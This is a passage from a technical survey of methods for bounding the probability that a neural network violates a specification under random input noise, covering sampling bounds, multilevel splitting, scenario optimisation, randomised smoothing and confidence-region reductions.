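At any input, the noise changes the output by at most a weighted sum of the changes in the individual parameters. This sum averages only about $0.009m$ and is rarely far from that value, so the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula.

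The result appeared as a technical report, and Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. The central identity and the bound on the noise are elementary, and readers can check them by hand. The theorem covers only noise that is small compared with the weights, but it shows that hard verification problems do not always depend on exact coincidences between weights.

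The same construction gives a second argument that approximating the probability to within a relative error is hard. If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum exceeds the threshold by $m/60$, so by continuity the violating set has positive volume. Otherwise, the set is empty.

### Trained networks

All these results concern the hardest networks of a given size. They show that no fast algorithm works for every network, but not whether one works for networks trained to classify images or control a vehicle. Soltanalian makes the same point about the smoothed version, which still starts with a network chosen to be hard. Soltanalian also lists properties that could make exact verification fast, including a fixed input dimension, a bounded number of unstable neurons and the margins that training creates.

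The difficulty depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons. If the noise is bounded and only 15 neurons can switch within its range, there are at most $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ activation patterns, even if the network has thousands of ReLUs. Gaussian noise is unbounded and can in principle switch almost any neuron, although patterns that occur only far from $x_0$ may have negligible probability. The pattern count alone does not determine the difficulty, since the running example has $2^n$ patterns and its violation probability is still easy to compute.

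In tests on trained networks, exact counting took much longer than deciding whether a violation exists. The tests used ACAS Xu, a common benchmark for verifiers made up of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Marzari and colleagues ran a modern worst-case verifier, α,β-CROWN, on five of these networks with one of the standard specifications. It found a violation in about 8 seconds on three of them and proved that none exists on the other two in 74 and 85 seconds. Their exact counter, which relied on an older verifier, did not finish within 24 hours on any of the ACAS Xu networks they report testing it on. Part of the difference comes from the software, so these run times do not measure how much harder counting is than deciding on trained networks.

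## Estimating the probability by sampling

The most direct way to estimate a violation probability is to draw noise at random, run the network on each noisy input and count the violations. This works for any architecture and any noise distribution one can sample from.

### How many samples are enough

Draw $N$ independent inputs, and let $V_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th input violates the specification and 0 otherwise. Each $V_i$ has mean $p$, the violation probability, and the estimate $\hat p$ is the average of the $V_i$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality for the variable $e^{\lambda N(\hat p - p)}$ gives

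$$\mathbb{P}(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda N \varepsilon}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda (V_1 - p)}\Big)^N \;\le\; e^{-\lambda N\varepsilon + N\lambda^2/8}.$$

The second step uses the fact that a variable between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most $\tfrac14$, whatever its distribution. The choice $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ makes the bound as small as possible, namely $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Underestimates obey the same bound, so the total chance of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. This is at most $\delta$ when

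$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, about 72,500 samples are enough. The formula does not include the input dimension or the size of the network, because the argument uses the network only through $V_i$, a coin flip with an unknown bias. A larger network makes each run slower but does not require more runs.

In the running example with $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, the true probability is 0.018, and these samples give an interval of roughly 0.008 to 0.028. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of $\tfrac14$, but the variance here is only about 0.018, so an interval computed from the binomial distribution of the number of violations is about four times narrower for the same samples.

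Sampling does not contradict the hardness results, mainly because its error is additive. On a 3-SAT network whose violation probability is either zero or $10^{-52}$, sampling returns zero. That estimate is within 0.01 of the true value in both cases, so it does not show whether the formula is satisfiable. Recovering the number of satisfying assignments of a formula with 20 variables would require an additive error below $2^{-21}$, which takes about $3 \times 10^{13}$ samples at the same $\delta$. Trying all $2^{20}$ assignments, about a million, would be far quicker. The guarantee can also fail with probability $\delta$, but allowing for this failure would not by itself make a small relative error easy to reach.

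### When violations are rare

Hoeffding's formula is wasteful for small probabilities. Showing that $p$ is below $10^{-6}$ with $\delta = 10^{-3}$ would take $3.8 \times 10^{12}$ samples. A simpler argument needs far fewer, provided that no violation turns up. If $p$ were above $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no violation in $N$ draws would be below $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is at most $\delta$ when

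$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 6.9 million samples for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-3}$.

A network that only just meets the requirement will almost always fail this test. A network with a violation probability of about $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the allowed maximum, will pass half the time. A tester can allow one violation by drawing 9.2 million samples instead, but must decide this before looking at the results.

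Whether millions of runs are practical depends on the network. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran ten billion samples through a small collision detector in about three minutes. Five million samples through an image classifier with two million parameters took about an hour. At that speed, certifying a probability bound of $10^{-6}$ takes less than an hour and a half, but a bound of $10^{-9}$ takes about eight weeks.

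### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, a method for rare events that dates from 1951, to neural networks. It writes a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones. Let $s(x)$ be a score that reaches zero when the input violates the specification, such as $f(x) - c$ in the running example. For levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(s(X) \ge 0) = \mathbb{P}(s(X) \ge L_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} \mathbb{P}\big(s(X) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

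The algorithm estimates the factors one at a time:

1. Draw $N$ inputs from the noise distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the level so that a fixed share of the inputs, such as the best-scoring 10%, lies above it. That share is the estimate of the current factor.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk. Every step proposes a small change and rejects it if the score would fall below the level. Otherwise it accepts the change with probability 1 if the noise density is higher at the new point, and with probability equal to the ratio of the densities if it is lower. This rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the copies distributed like noise that happens to exceed the level.
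5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero, and multiply the factors.

For $n = 2$ and $c = 7$, the violation probability is $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$. If 10% of the inputs survive at each level, the levels for $f(x)$ lie near 1.97, 3.31, 4.37, 5.26, 6.03 and 6.72. About 37% of the inputs above 6.72 also exceed 7, so the product is $10^{-6} \times 0.37$. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per walk, this takes about 60 million runs of the network. If the walks were long enough to make the copies independent, the relative error would be about 7%.

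Plain sampling needs about 480 million runs for the same accuracy, only eight times as many as splitting. But the number of runs that splitting needs grows with the logarithm of $1/p$. At $p = 10^{-12}$, splitting needs about 110 million runs for a relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs about $10^{14}$.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 specifications for the small collision detector, 172 of which have violations. It found a violation for each of the 172, typically in about three seconds, whereas ten billion plain samples missed the eight rarest. For more common violations, the two methods gave closely matching estimates. Splitting also worked on image classifiers, although inputs with more dimensions needed longer walks.

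They then tracked a digit classifier while training it to resist perturbations of radius 0.1. Its violation probability at radius 0.2 fell, but at radius 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training. The sound verifier they compared against ran out of memory at both larger radii.

The estimate has no confidence guarantee. It is unbiased if every walk samples perfectly from its target distribution and the score has a continuous distribution, but real walks are finite and start from copies of one another. They can also miss an isolated violating region if its surroundings have low scores, as in the 3-SAT networks. The estimate is then too low, and repeated runs can agree closely without revealing the error. If no violation exists, the algorithm would never finish, so Webb and colleagues stop it and return zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A zero therefore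 does not prove that no violation exists, but a positive estimate always comes with violating inputs that anyone can check.

Webb and colleagues built on a 2011 paper by Arnaud Guyader, Nicolas Hengartner and Eric Matzner-Løber, who analysed a version of splitting that discards only the lowest-scoring input at each step. With perfect walks, the number of steps before all inputs violate the specification follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N \ln(1/p)$. This gives both an estimate of $p$ and a confidence interval, though the interval relies on the walks being close to perfect. With $N = 1000$ and $p = 3.7 \times 10^{-7}$, the algorithm takes about 14,800 steps and its estimate has a relative error of 12%. Karim Tit, Teddy Furon and Mathias Rousset later applied this version to neural networks, and then used the network's gradients to guide the walks, as Webb and colleagues had suggested.

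### Sampling inside an over-approximation

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that produces more violations, and weights each sample by the ratio of the original density to the new one to correct for the change. But a poorly chosen distribution may almost never produce some of the violating inputs. Webb and colleagues rejected common forms of importance sampling because they scale badly with the input dimension.

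Mangal and colleagues propose to find the right region by static analysis. Their algorithm works backwards through the network from the violating outputs and computes a set of polyhedra that contains every violating input, along with some harmless ones. It then samples inside each polyhedron to estimate what share of it really violates the specification. If $A$ is the whole region, then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) = \mathbb{P}(X \in A)\;\mathbb{P}(\text{violation} \mid X \in A).$$

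In the running example with $n = 2$ and $c = 7$, every violation has at least one coordinate above 3.5, so sampling only from the region where this happens excludes no violations. The region has probability $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$, which is a sound upper bound on the violation probability. About one sample in 1,250 from the region is a violation, compared with one in 2.7 million under the original noise.

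The gain depends on how tight the region is. For $n = 100$ and $c = 60$, the same reasoning shows only that some coordinate exceeds 0.6. Practically every draw meets this condition, so it saves nothing. The probability of a general polyhedron can also be hard to compute. Mangal and colleagues add up the estimates for the polyhedra, which counts violations twice where polyhedra overlap. Their paper describes the algorithm but reports no experiments.

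### The scenario approach

Anderson and Sojoudi start from an optimisation problem. They look for the largest margin $r$ that the network keeps with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$:

$$\text{maximise } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}\big(m(X) \ge r\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

A condition of this kind, which must hold with a given probability, is a chance constraint, and it usually makes a problem nonconvex. The scenario approach, which comes from control theory, replaces it with one ordinary constraint per sample, $m(X_j) \ge r$ for $j = 1, \dots, N$. What remains is a linear program in one variable, whose solution is the smallest sampled margin:

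$$\hat r = \min_j m(X_j).$$

If $\hat r \ge 0$ and $N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\big(\ln\frac1\delta + 1\big)$, then the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1 - \delta$.

For a single margin, this is the zero-failure test with a larger sample. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the scenario formula requires 25,026 samples, and the zero-failure formula 11,508. The optimisation becomes useful when there is more to choose than one number. In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, the unknown is a whole set of outputs, such as a ball with a free centre and radius. The set must contain every sampled output, and the program chooses it so that its least safe point is as safe as possible. With $d$ free parameters the required number of samples is

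$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta + d\Big),$$

provided that the problem is convex in the parameters. Convexity matters because at most $d$ of the samples then determine the optimal set, so a new output rarely falls outside it.

The sufficient conditions apply to the family of sets. The network need not be convex, since only its sampled outputs are used. The constraints on the parameters must be convex, and the requirement that the set contain a given output must also be convex in the parameters. The set for an average of two parameter choices must also lie within the corresponding average of their two sets. Balls in any norm meet all these conditions.

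The choice of set should depend on the specification, as this example shows. Suppose the network applies a ReLU to each of two inputs, the noise is uniform over the diamond $|x_1 - 1| + |x_2| \le 1$, and an output is safe if $y_2 \ge -0.5$. All outputs are safe because a ReLU is never negative. They fill a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The smallest disc containing this triangle reaches down to $y_2 = -1$, so it cannot certify the network. A larger disc, centred at $(1, 0.75)$ with radius 1.25, also contains the triangle but reaches down only to $y_2 = -0.5$, so it can.

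Anderson and Sojoudi compared the largest noise radius each method could certify on MNIST. The noise is uniform, with the same maximum change for every pixel, and the violation probability must be at most 0.001. The table gives averages over ten images, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for sampling. The worst-case column shows the radius for which a relaxation-based verifier proved that no violation exists.

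| Hidden layers | Worst-case radius | *PROVEN* radius (time) | Sampling radius (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 ReLUs | 0.027 | 0.049 (0.04 s) | 0.350 (77 s) |
| 2 layers of 1024 ReLUs | 0.032 | 0.055 (0.9 s) | 0.607 (214 s) |
| 3 layers of 1024 ReLUs | 0.024 | 0.035 (22 s) | 0.645 (363 s) |
| 4 layers of 1024 ReLUs | 0.010 | 0.013 (67 s) | 0.569 (535 s) |

For the deepest network, the sampled radius is 44 times the *PROVEN* radius. On linear classifiers, where *PROVEN* needs no relaxation, the sampled radius was at most about 1.7 times as large, so most of the gap comes from the loose relaxation. However, each test compares the correct label with only one randomly chosen rival, so it does not show that the correct label beats all nine others. The search for the largest radius also repeats the test at several radii, each with risk $\delta$, so the total risk is somewhat higher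 than stated.

Even the radii obtained by sampling are conservative. For the smallest network and a permitted violation probability of 25%, the test used 101 samples and required all of them to be safe. In a later check of the certified radius on one image, only 0.3% of draws were violations.

On CIFAR-10, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* compares lower bounds on the margin for a network with five layers of 2048 ReLUs. At radius 0.005, about twice the radius that a worst-case verifier could certify, the average bound is $-1057$ from *PROVEN* and 33 from sampling. At very small radii, *PROVEN* gives the higher bound, which is suspicious. On the smallest MNIST network at radius 0.01, it guarantees an average margin of 24.5 with probability 99.9%, while the smallest margin among only 101 samples averages 14.3. These figures can hardly describe the same margins,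 so the two bounds may have been computed against different rival labels. The gap at larger radii is too wide to be explained this way.

The same work combines sampling with relaxation to save time. It replaces the deeper layers with linear lower bounds on the margin, then samples from the shallower network that remains. In networks with up to 25 layers, this cut the sampling time by a factor of up to nearly 100 and lowered the certified margin only slightly. The linear bounds generally require bounded noise, so this method does not extend directly to Gaussian inputs.

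### Guarantees for thresholds, counts and boxes

A user may want to know which threshold the network can meet, as well as whether it meets a given one. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) is a toolbox that measures the signed distance from each output to the boundary of the safe set, negative inside and positive outside, and estimates the distribution of that distance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of the entire estimated distribution function by $\varepsilon$, using the same number of samples, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, that Hoeffding's inequality requires for one threshold. In the running example, one batch of samples would bound $\mathbb{P}(f(x) > c)$ for every $c$ at once, so the user could choose $c$ afterwards.

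The toolbox also offers the scenario approach, which needs fewer samples but whose result depends on the most extreme one. The two methods give very different results for inputs with a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. A disc of radius 20,000 contained the outputs of a small network with the required probability of 99.9%. The distribution-function method shrank the radius to about 770 using 3.8 million samples, while the scenario approach shrank it only to about 16,200 using 12,510 samples.

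However, the smaller set carries a weaker guarantee. In another test, a network steered a taxiing aircraft from noisy camera images, and the aircraft had to stay within one metre of the centreline with probability 90%. It did not meet this requirement, and Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues calculated how much wider the limit would have to be. The distribution-function method used 381 simulations with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and widened the limit by 0.9 metres, just enough for 90% of the simulated runs to comply. Once $\varepsilon$ is allowed for, this guarantees a probability of only 80%. The scenario method used 126 samples and widened the limit by 1.25 metres, which guarantees the full 90% with 99.9% confidence.

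CountingProVe, a randomised counter by Marzari and colleagues, combines sampling with exact verification. It repeatedly cuts the input box in two and keeps one half at random, until an exact counter can finish on the remaining piece. After $s$ cuts, it multiplies the number of violations in that piece by $2^s$. Each half is equally likely to be kept, so the result equals the true count on average. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds the true count by a factor of $2^\beta$ or more with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The algorithm therefore divides each result by $2^\beta$ and takes the smallest value from $t$ independent runs, which is a lower bound on the number of violations with confidence at least $1 - 2^{-\beta t}$.

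CountingProVe places each cut at the median of sampled violations, so that both halves contain similar numbers of violations. This makes the bound tighter, but the guarantee holds wherever the cuts fall. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the violations. The exact counter takes up most of the computation, which is why plain sampling needed so much less in the collision-avoidance example.

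RF-ProVe, described in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026), looks for input regions where an output property holds, which can help engineers see where a controller is safe. It trains many shallow decision trees on random inputs labelled by the network. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those whose training samples all have the property. It then applies the zero-failure test inside each remaining box. If 1,379 fresh samples produce no failure, the property holds in at least 99.5% of the box's volume, with 99.9% confidence.

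On a benchmark in which aircraft rejoin a formation, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the target region with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and about 0.3% of the volume it returned was wrong. A sound method covered 79% with 1,002 regions in 656 seconds, without error. Without the fresh samples, RF-ProVe's error rose to 3.4%.

The guarantee is narrower than these results suggest. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, and a joint guarantee for 1,024 boxes would take about twice as many samples per box. The algorithm also accepts a box without fresh samples if the box already contains enough training samples. These are not an independent test, because the algorithm selected the box based on those samples having the property. The theorem guarantees coverage only with a number of training samples that grows exponentially with the input dimension. For four inputs and boxes with sides of $1/32$,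 that number is more than a billion, but the experiments used 20,000. The coverage figures are therefore estimates from separate random samples. All these shares refer to volume, so under Gaussian noise a user would have to draw the test samples from the noise distribution within each box.

### Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier

Randomised smoothing also runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input, but it answers a worst-case question. It replaces the original classifier $h$ with a smoothed one,

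$$g(x) = \text{the label that } h(x + w) \text{ takes most often}, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that $h$ returns the label $A$ with probability at least $p_A > \tfrac12$ under the noise. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that $g$ then returns $A$ for every input within distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of $x$. When the centre of the noise moves by $r$, the probability of $A$ falls fastest if a flat boundary separates $A$ from the other labels. Even then it is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half while $r < R$.

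Sampling gives a lower bound on $p_A$, with a confidence guarantee. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, no perturbation shorter than 0.58 can change the smoothed label. This guarantee does not cover the original classifier, which still changes its label on up to 1% of the noise and may be fooled by a much smaller perturbation. The certified radius grows very slowly with the number of samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the radius is only $3.8\sigma$ at $\delta = 0.001$.

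### What a confidence guarantee depends on

A confidence guarantee is not a proof, but reducing the risk $\delta$ takes relatively few extra samples because the sample size depends on $\delta$ only through its logarithm. In the Hoeffding example, lowering $\delta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ raises the number of samples from about 72,500 to 107,000.

Repeated testing is a more practical concern, because the guarantee covers only a single run of the procedure. If a developer keeps testing a bad network with new samples until it passes, a test with $\delta = 10^{-3}$ can give it an even chance of passing within about 700 attempts. An auditor should therefore fix the number of tests in advance and divide $\delta$ among them. A sound bound doesn't have this weakness, because a valid calculation cannot produce a false bound however often it is repeated.

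The other common objection, that the result depends on the assumed noise distribution, applies equally to sound bounds. In the running example with $n = 2$ and $c = 7$, increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1.1 raises the violation probability from $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ to $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$, a factor of nine. An exact calculation that assumed the wrong standard deviation would be off by the same factor. For $c = 3$, the same change raises the probability only from 0.018 to 0.029, so errors in the noise model matter most for rare failures.

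An advantage of sampling is that it needs draws from the noise distribution but no formula for it. Engineers can use recorded sensor noise directly in the test, whereas *PROVEN* assumes noise that is Gaussian or independent across coordinates. But the samples must be independent and come from the distribution the network will encounter in use. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* warns that measurements taken close together in time may not be independent. If the true distribution is one of a few known candidates, a tester can require the network to pass under each of them.

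## Replacing the noise by a confidence region

Sampling leaves a small risk that the bound is false. A worst-case verifier avoids this risk, but it requires a bounded set of inputs, and Gaussian noise can take any value. One can still use such a verifier by choosing a bounded set that contains the noisy input with high probability and proving that the network is safe on the whole set.

### The reduction and its proof

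Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, call a set $\mathcal{E}_p$ a $p$-level confidence region of $X$ if it contains $X$ with probability at least $p$. Let $S$ be the set of acceptable outputs, and suppose that $f(x) \in S$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{E}_p$. Whenever $X$ lands in $\mathcal{E}_p$, the output is then acceptable, so

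$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(X) \in S\big) \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}(X \in \mathcal{E}_p) \;\ge\; p.$$

The violation probability is therefore at most $1 - p$. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, the shape of the region or how the verifier works, so any sound worst-case verifier can be used.

For Gaussian noise with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the natural region is an ellipsoid:

$$\mathcal{E}_p = \{x : (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu) \le \chi^2_n(p)\}.$$

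The left side of the inequality is the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, and $\chi^2_n(p)$ is the value it falls below with probability $p$.

Engineers sometimes know only the mean and covariance of the noise. The same expression still has expectation $n$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $n/(1-p)$ with probability at most $1-p$. An ellipsoid with squared radius $n/(1-p)$ is therefore a confidence region for every distribution with that mean and covariance. No smaller ellipsoid of this shape would work for all of them, because one such distribution puts probability $p$ on the mean and spreads the rest over the ellipsoid's surface. This ellipsoid is much larger than the one for Gaussian noise. For 100 inputs and $p = 0.99$, its squared radius is 10,000, compared with 136 for Gaussian noise.

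To get the best bound, one looks for the largest region that is still safe:

$$\text{maximise } p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathcal{E}_p) \subseteq S.$$

The ellipsoids are nested, so bisection on the radius finds the answer with a few dozen calls to the verifier. But each call requires solving a worst-case problem, which is NP-hard in general, so Fazlyab and colleagues replace it with a semidefinite program that may reject some safe ellipsoids.

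### The running example with an exact verifier

Suppose that the verifier is exact. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\|x\|$, with equality when all coordinates are equal and nonnegative. A ball of radius $R$ around the origin is thus safe exactly when $R \le c/\sqrt n$, and the reduction gives

$$\mathbb{P}(f(x) > c) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\big(\chi^2_n > c^2/n\big).$$

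For $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, the largest safe ball has radius $3/\sqrt2$, and the bound is $e^{-2.25}$, about 0.105, while the true probability is 0.018. If only the mean and covariance are known, the bound is $n^2/c^2$, or 0.444.

The verifier made no error here, so the whole loss comes from the reduction, which counts every point outside the ball as a violation, although only about a sixth of the probability outside the ball belongs to actual violations. A quarter of the probability outside the ball lies where both inputs are negative and the output is zero. Another half lies where exactly one input is positive, but the probability that exactly one input is positive and the output exceeds 3 is only 0.0013.

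With 100 inputs the loss is much larger. The ball that holds 99% of the noise has radius 11.65, so it certifies only thresholds of $c = 116.5$ or more. The output has mean 39.9 and standard deviation 5.84, and a normal approximation puts its 99% threshold at 53.5, or about 54 after allowing for skewness. The output reaches 116.5 at the point in the ball where all 100 coordinates equal 1.165. This point is no farther from the origin than many ordinary draws, but an ordinary draw has about 50 negative coordinates, which contribute nothing to the output.

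Adding more inputs does not solve this problem. The ball must have a radius of about $\sqrt n$ to contain most of the noise, so it certifies a threshold of about $n$, while the output concentrates near $0.4n$. For a threshold between these values, such as $c = 60$ with 100 inputs, the safe ball has radius 6 and contains less than a hundred-millionth of the noise, so the resulting bound on the violation probability is practically 1.

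The ball's bound is tighter when there are few inputs and violations are rare. For $n = 2$ and $c = 7$ the bound is $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$, and the true probability is $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$. Both shrink like $e^{-c^2/4}$ as $c$ grows, because the nearest violating inputs dominate the true probability. The ratio between them depends heavily on dimension. For the linear classifier from the first section, whose violation probability is about $10^{-9}$ in every dimension, the largest safe ball gives a bound of $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for two inputs and $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ for ten.

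### Choosing another region

The reduction loses nothing when the region is the set of all safe inputs, but computing the probability of that set is the original problem. A useful region must be close in shape to the safe set, with a probability that is easy to compute and a worst case that is easy to bound.

Minimizing volume is the wrong aim when choosing a confidence region, although the Gaussian ellipsoid does have the smallest volume of any region with probability $p$. In the running example, lowering a negative coordinate never changes the output, so one can extend the safe ball without limit in those directions. The extended region, which contains all $x$ with $\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)^2 \le c^2/n$, has the same worst case as the ball but a higher probability. A box that requires every $x_i \le c/n$ is also unbounded on the negative side, and its probability is $\Phi(c/n)^n$.

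| Region | Bound on the violation probability, $n = 2$, $c = 3$ | Threshold certified at 99%, $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid from mean and covariance | 0.444 | 1000 |
| One-sided box | 0.129 | 372 |
| Gaussian ball | 0.105 | 116.5 |
| Ball extended over negative coordinates | 0.043 | 89 |
| True value | 0.018 | about 54 |

The extended ball uses the fact that $f$ never decreases when an input increases. A general network has no such property to exploit.

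Taking the union of several safe regions can also improve the fit. For $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, the boxes with upper corners $(3, 0)$, $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(0, 3)$ are all safe, and together they lower the bound from 0.129 to 0.064. The verification method of Li and colleagues automates this. It starts from one bounded set that contains, for example, more than 99.999% of the noise, and divides it using regression trees fitted to sampled outputs, so that the cuts fall near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The samples only guide the cuts, so the bounds remain sound. If the noise is correlated, the method first changes coordinates so that the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities.

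On nine collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, the method left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, it left between 8% and 65%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very rapidly with the dimension.

### Characteristic functions

A different approach keeps the distribution and follows it through the network. Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, represent each random quantity $Y$ by its characteristic function, $\psi_Y(t) = \mathbb{E}\,e^{itY}$. This function always exists, even for noise without a mean, and determines the distribution completely. An affine layer changes it by a simple formula. For the ReLU, the starting point is the identity

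$$2e^{it\max(0,y)} = 1 + e^{ity} + e^{ity}\,\mathrm{sgn}(y) - \mathrm{sgn}(y),$$

which one can check separately for positive and negative $y$. Taking expectations gives

$$\psi_{\mathrm{ReLU}(Y)}(t) = \tfrac12\big(1 + \psi_Y(t)\big) + \tfrac{i}{2}\big(\mathcal{H}\psi_Y(t) - \mathcal{H}\psi_Y(0)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hilbert transform, an integral that accounts for the sign terms. A computer approximates it by a finite sum. A final integral converts the output's characteristic function into a probability.

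This works very well on the running example. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, give a closed form for the ReLU of a Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian input it reduces to

$$\psi(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, e^{-t^2/2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\big(-it/\sqrt2\big),$$

where erfc is the complementary error function. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs, so that of $f(x)$ is $\psi(t)^n$, and one numerical integral gives

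$$\mathbb{P}(f(x) > c) = \frac12 + \frac1\pi \int_0^\infty \frac{\mathrm{Im}\big(e^{-itc}\,\psi(t)^n\big)}{t}\,dt.$$

For 100 inputs and $c = 60$, the violation probability is about $7 \times 10^{-4}$. Because the output is skewed, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give only $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$.

The product rule requires independence, but neurons in an ordinary network share their inputs. Pilipovsky and colleagues nevertheless multiply the neurons' characteristic functions to get that of the output. Two small networks show how large the error can be. The probability of exceeding 3 is 0.0027 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$ and 0.067 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. The product rule gives 0.018 for both, because each neuron has the same distribution as in the running example. The method can overestimate or underestimate the probability,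 so it gives an estimate, not a sound bound.

Pilipovsky and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, drawing the inputs from Cauchy distributions. These distributions have no mean or covariance, so the moment ellipsoid does not exist, but a box of known probability would still be a valid confidence region. In one trial the method estimated a 23.6% probability of meeting the specification, against a reference value of 27.9%. With good settings, the average error was about 0.02 and each network took 18 seconds. Pilipovsky and colleagues attribute the errors to the numerical integration, but refining the step size from 0.5 to 0.1 left the average error at about 0.02, which suggests that neglected dependence may also contribute. The reference values came from 10,000 random samples, with a standard error of at most half a percentage point,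 so plain sampling was already more accurate than the method.

The follow-up by Thompson and colleagues makes the product rule exact for a different problem, in which the input is fixed and the weights are random, as in a Bayesian neural network. If each neuron has its own independent weights, the neurons are independent too. The result covers one such layer with a fixed linear output. They also measured the error from assuming a Gaussian output. For a layer of 128 neurons, one method that makes this assumption had an error in the probability of any event of at most 0.017 for the average test input, but up to 0.064 for the worst one, and it underestimated the tails.

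### Sound bounds on the output distribution

Suppose two neurons each have the distribution of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. We can bound the probability that their sum exceeds 3, whatever their dependence. The sum can exceed 3 only if at least one neuron exceeds 1.5, so the probability is at most $2Q(1.5) = 0.134$. It is at least $Q(3) = 0.0013$, since one neuron above 3 is enough. The interval contains the answers for both tiny networks, but its upper bound is about a hundred times its lower bound.

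Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, narrow such intervals by also tracking what is known about the dependence between neurons. They describe each neuron by a list of intervals, each with a lower and an upper probability. They describe the dependence by lower and upper bounds on a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. The method updates both kinds of bound soundly at each layer, so the final bounds on the probability hold for every input distribution that fits the stated information. The noise therefore need not be known exactly. However, summing $n$ neurons with $N$ intervals each creates $N^n$ combinations, unless some of them are merged.

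Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, avoid the question of dependence by working in the input space. Their algorithm evaluates the sum over activation patterns directly and divides each polytope in the sum into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. If the noise density is polynomial on each simplex, the algorithm integrates it exactly. For other densities, it uses an upper and a lower approximation, which give guaranteed bounds on the probability. The bounds converge to the true value as the simplices shrink. For activation functions other than the ReLU, the method encloses the network between two ReLU networks.

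The number of polytopes again limits the method to few inputs. Kofnov and colleagues tested small networks with one to three random inputs, and the average distance between their bounds ranged from less than 0.0001 to 0.076. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) also starts from the affine pieces. It gives numerically tractable expressions for the probability of each piece, derives output distributions from them and checks the results against random samples.

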